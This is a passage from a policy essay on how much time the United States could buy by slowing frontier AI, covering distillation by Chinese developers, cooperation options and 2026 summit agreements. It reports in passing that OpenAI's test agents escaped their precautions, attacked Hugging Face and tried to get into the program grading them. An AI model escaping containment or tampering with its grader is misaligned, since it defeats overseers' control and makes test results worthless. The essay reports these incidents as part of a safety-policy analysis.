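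One option is to limit what goes into AI development, such as how much compute companies can use or how far they can automate their research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect. If each doubling of compute corresponds to 3.25 months of lead, American companies would lose about three months by giving up half their compute, and all 6.5 months only by giving up three quarters.

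By the same arithmetic, a one-time halving of compute would set American companies back by about three months, after which they would advance at the old rate as their compute grew again. Keeping progress slow would require holding their compute down year after year while Chinese companies were free to add more.

The other way is to let companies keep building but make them hold each new model longer before releasing it. Suppose learning from American releases saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six. Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the countries may hardly change. ChinaTalk suggests that the true gap might even widen, and that American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

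Holding models back from release gives outsiders longer to prepare for each one but does not delay when a company first builds a dangerous model. It could make pacing safer if the government combined it with limits on compute, because Chinese developers would have less to copy while American companies were moving slowly. It would also create a political problem, since Chinese models would appear to catch up with the American models available to the public, even if the true lead had not changed.

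The window formula shows how much time this dependence could provide. As before, L is the lead, s is American speed and c is Chinese speed, with full speed equal to 1. Suppose half of Chinese speed comes from China's own work and the other half rises and falls with American speed:

c = 0.5 + 0.5s

Putting this into the formula gives:

window = L / (c − s) = 2L / (1 − s)

delay = 2L

If the United States halves its speed, China slows to three-quarters of its speed. With a seven-month lead, the delay is 14 months, the same as under the agreement that slowed China by a quarter. The delay doesn't depend on how sharply American companies slow, because Chinese developers slow with them. The next table shows how the delay changes with the lead and with the share of Chinese speed that depends on American speed.

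| Lead | No dependence | A quarter | Half | Three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.3 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |

These delays use up the whole lead. If American leaders insisted on keeping three months in reserve, a three-month lead would allow no delay.

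The Institute estimates that distillation closes half of the gap that compute alone would create. This doesn't directly show that half of Chinese *speed* depends on the United States, but it implies the same limit. A Chinese developer that learned nothing from American models would reach each level of capability about 13 months after the original American schedule. American companies could therefore fall up to 13 months behind that schedule, twice their 6.5-month lead, before that developer passed them.

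The two calculations differ in how the lead would shrink. In the formula, Chinese developers slow down as soon as American companies do, but in reality they could keep learning from American models already available. They might close most of the gap quickly and then struggle to overtake American companies, which would leave the United States only narrowly ahead for much of the slowdown. A unilateral slowdown therefore suits someone who only wants to avoid being overtaken better than someone who wants to keep a comfortable lead.

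### How firm the dependence is

American companies are trying to end this dependence on distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs that someone is extracting it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse, so failed attempts at distillation cost money. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, testers posing as attackers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1% of the time.

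If the defenses hold, the lead will grow, but Chinese developers will have less reason to slow down when American companies do. These effects cancel out in the Institute's figures. With perfect defenses, the lead would eventually rise from 6.5 months to 13 and Chinese developers would no longer depend on American companies, leaving the delay available without an agreement at 13 months. But the United States would be in a stronger position, because all 13 months would be an actual lead and it would not have to trust an estimate of how Chinese developers might respond.

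The defenses may not hold, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. A gray market in China resells access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some sellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models became much better after training on these reconstructions.

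Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When an AI agent edits a file or runs a test, the action often takes place on the customer's computer, where the customer can record it. A Chinese developer can collect these actions, check whether the code works, and train on what succeeds without ever seeing the reasoning behind it. Of the 16 million exchanges by Chinese developers that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign focused on this kind of work. According to ChinaTalk, coding is also where China is closest to the United States. This makes a slowdown harder, because AI needs coding skill to build its successors and attack other people's software.

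Chinese developers also do a good deal of original work. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. Moonshot has far fewer resources than its American rivals, yet only Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models score higher than K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. We can't tell from the score alone how Moonshot achieved it, and Anthropic has accused the company of distilling on an industrial scale. But even Anthropic says Chinese models have stayed close partly because of talent, along with distillation and loopholes in the export controls.

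Some leaders of Chinese AI companies think copying is a poor strategy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly did so partly to avoid angering the White House and partly because distillation could help ByteDance close the gap but would hardly let it move ahead. DeepSeek head Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. DeepSeek has since produced important methods for running models more efficiently.

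Ho doubts that companies with little compute will innovate faster than those with a lot. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the largest advances, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. American companies can also copy Chinese innovations, particularly when the models are open. Ho's argument suggests that China is unlikely to overtake the US if the US develops AI at full speed, but it is less reassuring if the US deliberately slows down.

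If American models stopped improving for a year or more, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to do the slower work that distillation now lets them skip. Kevin Xu, in Interconnected, describes distillation by Chinese companies as mainly a quick way to make up for missing data. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that companies distilled from Claude "just to be fast" when they could have built their own infrastructure. The Institute estimated Chinese dependence on American models while American companies were racing ahead, so its estimate could overstate how much Chinese developers would slow during a long American slowdown. An agreement would have the advantage of not relying on this uncertain dependence to restrain them.

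### What a month is worth when progress accelerates

A seven-month lead means more when each month brings more progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, they were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thinks AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. At the new rate, a six-month lead contains about as much progress as a 12-month lead did before.

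Mozilla's figures show the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubling every 5.5 months and open models lagging by 4.4 months, which means closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do. If the doubling time fell by half, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. The doubling time has already shortened in hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security experts. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also 5.7 months behind, so at the newer rate closed models could complete tasks twice as long. At the older rate, the same lag would have made those tasks only about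 1.5 times as long.

How far the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends partly on whether Chinese developers have sped up too. If American companies now move at twice their former speed and Chinese companies have not sped up, the United States could halve its speed and keep its whole lead. Giving up the recent acceleration in this way would be close to Eth's idea of pacing. Ho expects that American companies' ability to run more AI researchers could widen the gap in the next few years, even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

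But Chinese developers could adopt the same methods some months later, and each month of lead that the United States had given up would then be a bigger loss. Anthropic seems to consider this a real possibility. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the estimate, which covers only one company. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of a Chinese developer, so the difference between the two countries' rates of acceleration, the most important number for this argument, is unknown.

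### Whether any lead would feel large enough

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) claimed in its headline that China had caught up, but the article acknowledged that Kimi might owe something to American technology. DeepSeek had caused a similar panic eighteen months earlier, and Chinese models have remained behind on general benchmarks ever since. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia and wanted to sell more chips to China, said the country was "just nanoseconds behind".

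Qian thinks such reactions have little to do with benchmarks. In Qian's account, Americans combine different worries about China into one argument against regulating AI at home. These worries cover AI's inputs, such as talent, electricity and data, and its outputs, such as commercial products and the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. People then treat any Chinese strength in these areas as a sign that China is winning, even when it has little effect on who has the most capable models.

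Qian finds several of these supposed advantages weaker than they look. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of limited use without advanced chips. China's large population doesn't give its developers a special supply of text, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and the big Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their data. Qian concludes that neither talent nor electricity would matter much during a pacing window.

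Qian's explanation is psychological and hard to test, and there are also sound reasons for caution. Estimates of the lead range from three to nine months, and the share of Chinese progress that depends on the United States is even more uncertain. An official who worries that the lead is only three months has good reason to want a longer one. But Qian is right that better measurements won't show whether the lead is long enough unless someone says how long it needs to be. Qian fears that "get ahead first" would otherwise become a permanent argument against slowing down. American leaders could avoid this by deciding, before the next impressive Chinese model comes out, how many months of the lead they are willing to give up.

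## Forms of cooperation and how much time each could buy

Calls for cooperation with China on AI range from sharing safety research to halting development together. Amodei's plan covers much of that range. The New Indian Express counts four levels of coordination in the plan and names three: a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the lowest level, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement at the third, and a full pause at the highest. Amodei also suggests, in a single sentence, sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing.

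He has less hope for the higher levels. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes him hoping that Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on the bioweapons ban when they met in September, but expecting a speed limit to be "very difficult". According to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a Chinese news report, he told CBS that he did not know whether a speed limit was possible but that people should try. He also wants any global slowdown, at least in the near term, to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thinks an agreement to pause is "unlikely".

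### What cooperation does to the pacing window

An agreement can lengthen the pacing window by slowing Chinese developers, or by showing American officials how fast those developers are moving so that the officials need to hold less of the lead in reserve. For example, if the lead is seven months and Chinese developers don't slow down, a three-month reserve leaves four months of delay. If inspections convinced American officials that a one-month reserve was enough, the delay could be six months. Inspections could also show that the lead was shorter than officials thought, perhaps only three months.

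Some cooperation makes AI safer without changing or revealing anyone's speed. This doesn't lengthen the window, but it can reduce the delay that safety work requires. In the earlier example, a 12-month delay required China to go no faster than 79% of full speed. If shared research cut the necessary delay to nine months, 89% would be slow enough, so China would have to slow down only about half as much.

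The table orders the main forms of cooperation by how much they restrain development. The figure for the speed limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimates for an American waiting period.

| Form | What it requires | Effect | Time it could buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talks and shared safety research | Willingness to meet and publish | Lowers risk at a given speed | None directly |
| Incident warnings | A working channel and prompt, honest reports | Lowers risk at a given speed | None directly |
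| Common tests before release | Agreed tests and access to unreleased models | Lowers risk and reveals some of China's progress | Perhaps a month or two, through a smaller reserve |
| Joint bans on particular uses | Safeguards that users cannot easily remove | Lowers risk at a given speed | None directly |
| Agreed triggers for slowing | Measurable warning signs and a fixed response | Slows China once a trigger is reached | As long as the response lasts |
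| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Limits on using new models to build their successors | Slows China all the time | About 2 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Mutual pause | Control over large training runs and some research | Stops China's progress at the frontier | A month for every month it lasts |

Triggers, speed limits and pauses all need some form of inspection, so they would make China's speed more visible as well as reducing it.

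### Talks, warnings and common tests

MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggested that the two governments begin by exchanging information about risks and how to assess them, without expecting to agree on anything. Ahead of the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made more ambitious proposals: an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, a regular working group, a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The governments agreed on an incident channel that month.

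The think tank also wanted them to define a "genuine security threat" from AI. The phrase comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which contrasted such threats with technological competition. Without a definition, Beijing could treat any American safety proposal as an attempt to hold back its companies, and Washington could treat any strong Chinese model as a danger.

Publishing safety research could help even if China published nothing in return. Chinese developers might use it in open-weight models used worldwide, and the Center for American Progress doubts that better alignment gives any country a lasting competitive advantage. That is too optimistic for research that also improves capabilities. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at engineering, and if it helped Chinese companies develop models faster, the pacing window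 would shrink. *The Scramble Getting in Position to Pace the Frontier*, an essay on how a US-China deal might come about, raises the question of how governments could limit the capability gains from safety research. They would probably have to choose which research to share.

Incident warnings depend on companies quickly telling their governments about embarrassing failures. OpenAI took days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own test. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the American government was responsible. A warning would make such suspicion less likely but would reveal little about how fast either country was developing AI.

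Evidence about incidents might still persuade China to slow down for its own reasons. The Center for American Progress cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks honesty about what Americans are seeing is a "huge way to influence China". The Center recommended opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is skeptical of what talks can achieve, because it sees little willingness in Beijing to make and keep robust AI safety commitments. That objection is stronger against commitments that require American companies to slow down than against a briefing or a published paper, since the United States loses little if Beijing ignores those.

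Common tests would require companies in both countries to show unreleased models to outsiders. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a related rule for models well beyond the state of the art, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Each country would observe a "defensive catch-up period" when one of its models crossed an agreed threshold, giving others time to repair their systems. The United States could also let selected Chinese firms check their code with Mythos, provided Anthropic's engineers ran the tests and limited the firms' usage.

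Like any delay to release, a catch-up period would not slow development. American officials would learn something about China's progress from tests, but only for the models that Chinese companies submitted. A company could withhold its best model, so the table lists only a month or two for tests.

### Bans on particular uses

Under a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, each government would promise not to use AI to develop such weapons and would make its companies stop customers from doing so. A Plebe's Site objects to the promise. It calls relying on an enemy to keep its word national suicide, because the United States might not detect a violation until China used the weapon.

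This objection applies less to the duty to stop customers, because each government benefits from keeping such weapons away from terrorists even if the other cheats. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, give the example of someone adapting a language model for biochemistry and using it to invent a new pathogen. They think eliminating this risk would be difficult, but more feasible if the two countries worked together. China Books Review cites the agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons as a precedent, and proposes that both governments extend the principle to AI-accelerated threats to biosecurity.

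Open-weight models are the main difficulty. A company that runs its own model can block dangerous requests, but someone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards. A serious ban would therefore have to stop companies from publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological skills. This would restrict what Chinese developers release but still let them build more capable models in private.

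### Shared warning signs and brakes

Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and former head of Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, proposes that the two governments negotiate when to brake AI development instead of how fast it should go (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). The two countries are unlikely to agree about censorship or military AI, but neither benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (Falcucci) similarly argues that countries may agree more easily on what everyone could lose than on what each could gain.

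The pact would work as follows:

1. The governments agree on early warning signs. These could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, rapid gains in dangerous biological or cyber skills, unusual increases in the use of compute, and methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.
2. When the signs show that developers are approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards are improving, the developers slow or stop specified work before they reach it.
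3. The governments make cheating easy enough to detect, and costly enough, that each prefers to comply.

The idea has a precedent in *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for companies in which a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and pauses certain research whenever a model fails. Other developers then pause too while they investigate. Companies could also respond without stopping work altogether. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government encourage companies that cross a threshold to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

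Choosing the thresholds would be hard because some of Wagman's signs have already appeared. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to get into the program grading them, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If the governments set the thresholds near today's levels, they would be agreeing to slow down almost immediately, which Trump has refused to do. If they chose much higher thresholds, they would have to guess how high was safe.

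The governments would also have to decide whose models trigger a stop. If each country stopped only when its own models reached a certain level, the United States, with a seven-month lead, would stop first, and China would keep going until it caught up. If both countries had to stop as soon as either reached that level, the United States would keep its lead, but China would have to stop because of a danger that its own models did not yet pose.

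Amodei's condition that a slowdown protect the American lead favors the second arrangement. But Salib and Goldstein predict in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", their term for holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal.

The most common objection to the pact is that China would cheat. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible but thinks the parties only need to make cheating not worth the risk. The US lead leaves some room for error. If both countries agreed to stop but China secretly continued at full speed, it would take four months to reduce a seven-month lead to a three-month reserve. Inspectors who usually discovered cheating within two months would be fast enough. They would have to be faster if AI had automated Chinese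 research, because China would then make much more progress in each month of cheating.

### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

A speed limit would apply all the time, whether or not there had been a warning sign. Amodei models it on Cold War missile limits, but the most concrete version is the 60-to-90-day wait he wants Congress to require. The AI Futures Project estimates that the resulting delays would range from about two to five months.

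These delays are shorter than a seven-month lead, so the United States could accept them without China and still be ahead, although the longest would cut its lead to two months. If China adopted the same rule, the United States could delay for the same time without giving up its lead, and could consider waiting longer. A shared rule of 60 to 90 days would therefore protect the lead more than it would add time, and the year or two that Amodei hopes for would require something much stricter.

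The New Indian Express objects that outsiders cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving itself. A data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Governments could instead limit an input that is easier to observe, such as compute, but Amodei concedes that companies may find ways around such limits.

*The Scramble* proposes a simpler rule under which companies keep developing AI for now but stop before recursive self-improvement. In its scenario, an alarmed president seeks an agreement within two to four weeks. An interim deal would then restrict the largest data centers and gain about three months. During that time, the United States would put enormous resources into verification so that the countries could replace the interim deal with a lasting one that included other nations.

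This plan is partly meant to address the worry that a treaty would come too late. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, but the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. Three months is well within most estimates of the American lead, so the United States could begin before China agreed. The essay's guess is that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies had stopped, because it would have no newer American models to distill.

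Moving quickly is risky because the first deal would rely on spies, satellites and inspections, and a mistake about a hidden data center could be serious. The essay also discusses what would happen if both countries kept buying chips during the slowdown. They could train much larger models as soon as it ended and recover some of the time they had given up.

### A treaty against superintelligence

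Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and have written a full draft treaty. Its main limit is on the total number of calculations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
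| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |

The treaty would forbid training models as large as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing AI.

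The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. Members would find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones. They would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could disrupt their AI projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues propose reaching these terms in stages because, they acknowledge, the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist.

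They also admit that the treaty has considerable drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of more capable AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could expose secrets. New controls could give authoritarian governments more power, though Scher and colleagues expect this danger to be greater if AI development continues. The United States would also give up its technological lead, which conflicts with Amodei's condition for a global slowdown.

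A limit on FLOP gets weaker as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. R1 was four times over the limit, so two doublings in efficiency would bring an equally capable model under it. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms and let members change the limits later. But checking what researchers are working on is harder than counting chips, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

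In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) object more broadly to any AI disarmament. They consider it a nonstarter because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the science, medicine and wealth it could produce, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or health care. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that societies already take strict precautions against much smaller risks. This is persuasive if the risk is anywhere near that high and no milder measure would reduce it enough. Amodei puts the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10% to 25%, yet he calls for pacing instead of a pause.

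### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries develop the best AI together. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let the other catch up at any time by sharing its model. But either country could share an inferior model and secretly keep a better one. If a joint laboratory always had the best model, neither country would need to worry about this.

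The laboratory would combine a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and pay enough to attract the best researchers. Both governments would put their AI investment into it and help it acquire more compute than any competitor. It would build one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also split the compute used to run finished models (inference compute) roughly equally, because a country gains little from the best model if it can run far fewer copies than its rival.

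Such a laboratory would not slow AI development by itself, and its combined money and talent might even speed it up. But it would remove the main reason not to slow down, because both countries would get each new model at the same time. Researchers from each country would also see their colleagues' work, so the governments would know more about each other's progress than inspectors could tell them.

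The laboratory must stay ahead of everyone else to be credible. If Anthropic or Google continued at full speed outside it, the laboratory could not slow down without losing its lead and its purpose. The two governments would therefore still need to restrain their other companies at home.

Either government could also use what it learned from the laboratory in a secret project. Goldstein and Salib answer that such a project would have to compete with the world's best-funded and best-staffed laboratory. That would deter a small project, but a government able to fund half the laboratory might also be able to hide a large one. The United States would also have more to give up. If its lead in inference compute matched Parrack's nine-to-one estimate for total compute, an equal split would reduce the American share from 90% to 50%.

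### Whether two countries are enough

Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. They think an American pause without China would buy around six months.

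If "a couple of years" means 24 months, a US-China agreement could give the United States up to two years of delay before developers elsewhere caught up. That would be enough for Amodei's extra year or two, but not for the many years that Lifland expects safety work to take. China would come under pressure sooner, because if it stopped seven months behind the United States, a developer 24 months behind the United States would catch up with China after 17 months. Beijing might then want to leave the agreement or force others into it, while Washington was still comfortable with its lead.

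Developers elsewhere might take longer than this if they rely as much as Chinese companies do on learning from the leaders' models, because a halt would leave them no newer models to learn from. Brundage and Werner make the converse point that as the two powers advance the state of the art, they make it easier for others to reproduce their systems. But a halt of several years, like a long American slowdown, would give followers time to do their own research.

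China's participation would help with open-weight models, since nearly all its leading models are open. An agreement could restrict future releases, but not models people had already downloaded. Those models are a greater problem for preventing misuse than for preserving a lead. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help build a weapon, while a country trying to overtake the United States needs a better model than any it can download.

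Other countries would have their own reasons to resist. The New Indian Express points out that India is behind both powers, and that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would slow India too. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the risks, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a country refused to join, export controls on chips would make it harder for it to build frontier models. Disrupting its AI project would be a last resort, and doing so to a nuclear-armed country such as India could start a conflict more dangerous than the project itself.

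## What the two governments have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to slow its development. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again on December 14 and 15 in Miami. The table shows their progress on each form of cooperation.

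| Form | State in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Talks | An official AI Dialogue, set up in September |
| Incident warnings | A channel agreed in September, with no public rules for using it |
| Common tests before release | A stated American hope of comparing methods, with no joint tests |
| Joint bans on particular uses | A spoken understanding about military decisions |
| Triggers, speed limits and pauses | None |

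### From Geneva to Beijing

Official talks on AI began under Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden. Fudan University in Shanghai traces them to Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, mainly to discuss military uses of AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* in The Straits Times. The governments had still not resumed the Geneva talks in May 2026, when *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged them to do so.

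MacCarthy and Schonander thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos had changed the administration's attitude, because officials were now considering a government review of new models before release. They wanted the Beijing summit to lay the groundwork for a common understanding of AI's dangers, without negotiating specific commitments.

On May 19, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed at their summit to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The ministry's spokesperson said the dialogue was meant to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a narrower purpose, speaking of a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

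Neither description addresses the speed of AI development. Bessent's was about keeping AI away from third parties such as terrorists and criminals, which both governments can want while racing each other. AI may also have been a minor item for the White House at that point. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* summarizes the official list of results at length, including aircraft, beef and soybeans, but does not mention AI.

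Before the September summit, the administration suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. The Center considered self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents. The attack on Hugging Face supports that view, since OpenAI had its own safety precautions in place when its agents escaped.

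### The Washington texts

Economic officials prepared the incident channel. They discussed it in New York on September 20, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). American officials announced the plan before the presidents met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

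According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026), Xi told Trump at the White House on September 24 that the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more. He wanted them to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. American export controls are meant to guard against China, so Xi was also stating a grievance.

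The White House then published its list of results in *Fact Sheet* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two lists use nearly identical wording on AI. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Neither mentions pacing, testing or any limit on what companies may build.

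The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, although researchers normally reserve that term for AI far more capable than people. In the American text, the presidents agreed to use the new term, and the channel is for "SI incidents". The Chinese text includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange was to take place "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

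The disagreement over the name is harmless if both governments mean the same technology. But they published different accounts of a single word within a day of each other, which suggests they may struggle to agree on harder definitions, such as what counts as an incident.

The Chinese text also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum would cover military crises generally, and could matter as much as the AI channel if one side mistook an AI's actions for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

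### Shenzhen and the military understanding

In November, shortly before the next summit, Bessent explained the purpose of the talks more fully. He expected the countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgment in command. He added that as AI advanced, they would need to manage new kinds of risk and show that two competitors could also act responsibly. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes these remarks.

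This goes beyond the May aim of keeping AI from non-state actors, because it covers what the two countries' own companies do before they release a model. If the two countries compared methods, American officials would learn how a Chinese laboratory tests its models but would not see the models themselves. They would still learn little about how far Chinese developers had got, so they would have no better reason to keep a smaller reserve.

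Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, three days after new American chip restrictions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

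The Chinese account is much less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, as he had in September. It doesn't mention the Dialogue, the incident channel or any agreement on military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Outsiders therefore know of it mainly through Bessent.

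Even as Bessent described it, the arrangement's scope is unclear. "Any military decisions" could cover an AI system choosing which supply truck to send first, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of an operation. "Involved" is equally vague, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds is involved but may not be exercising much judgment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

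Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI unless the governments define which decisions humans must make. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The 2024 nuclear statement was easier to understand because it covered a single decision that only a few people can make.

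### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel comes closer to a working safety measure than anything else the two governments have agreed. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche raised the case of American AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese infrastructure. In such a case, a prompt call with technical details that Chinese investigators could check might prevent retaliation.

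For that call to help, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone notices the incident.
2. The company responsible realizes that its own AI caused it.
3. The company tells its government.
4. Officials decide that the event qualifies and contact the right office in the other country.
5. Officials there believe what they hear.

The Hugging Face attack stalled between the first two steps for days, during which the US government could not have warned anyone through any channel.

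The third step depends on the law, which Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, examine in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of company commitments, covers finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no duty to notify a regulator and no reporting deadlines. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator.

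Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Center for American Progress, and members of Congress demanded hearings. A company that expects this treatment may wait until it is sure of the facts. Waiting makes legal sense, but the warning would then come too late for a hotline to be useful. A reporting law could reduce the delay by setting a short deadline for a first, incomplete notice.

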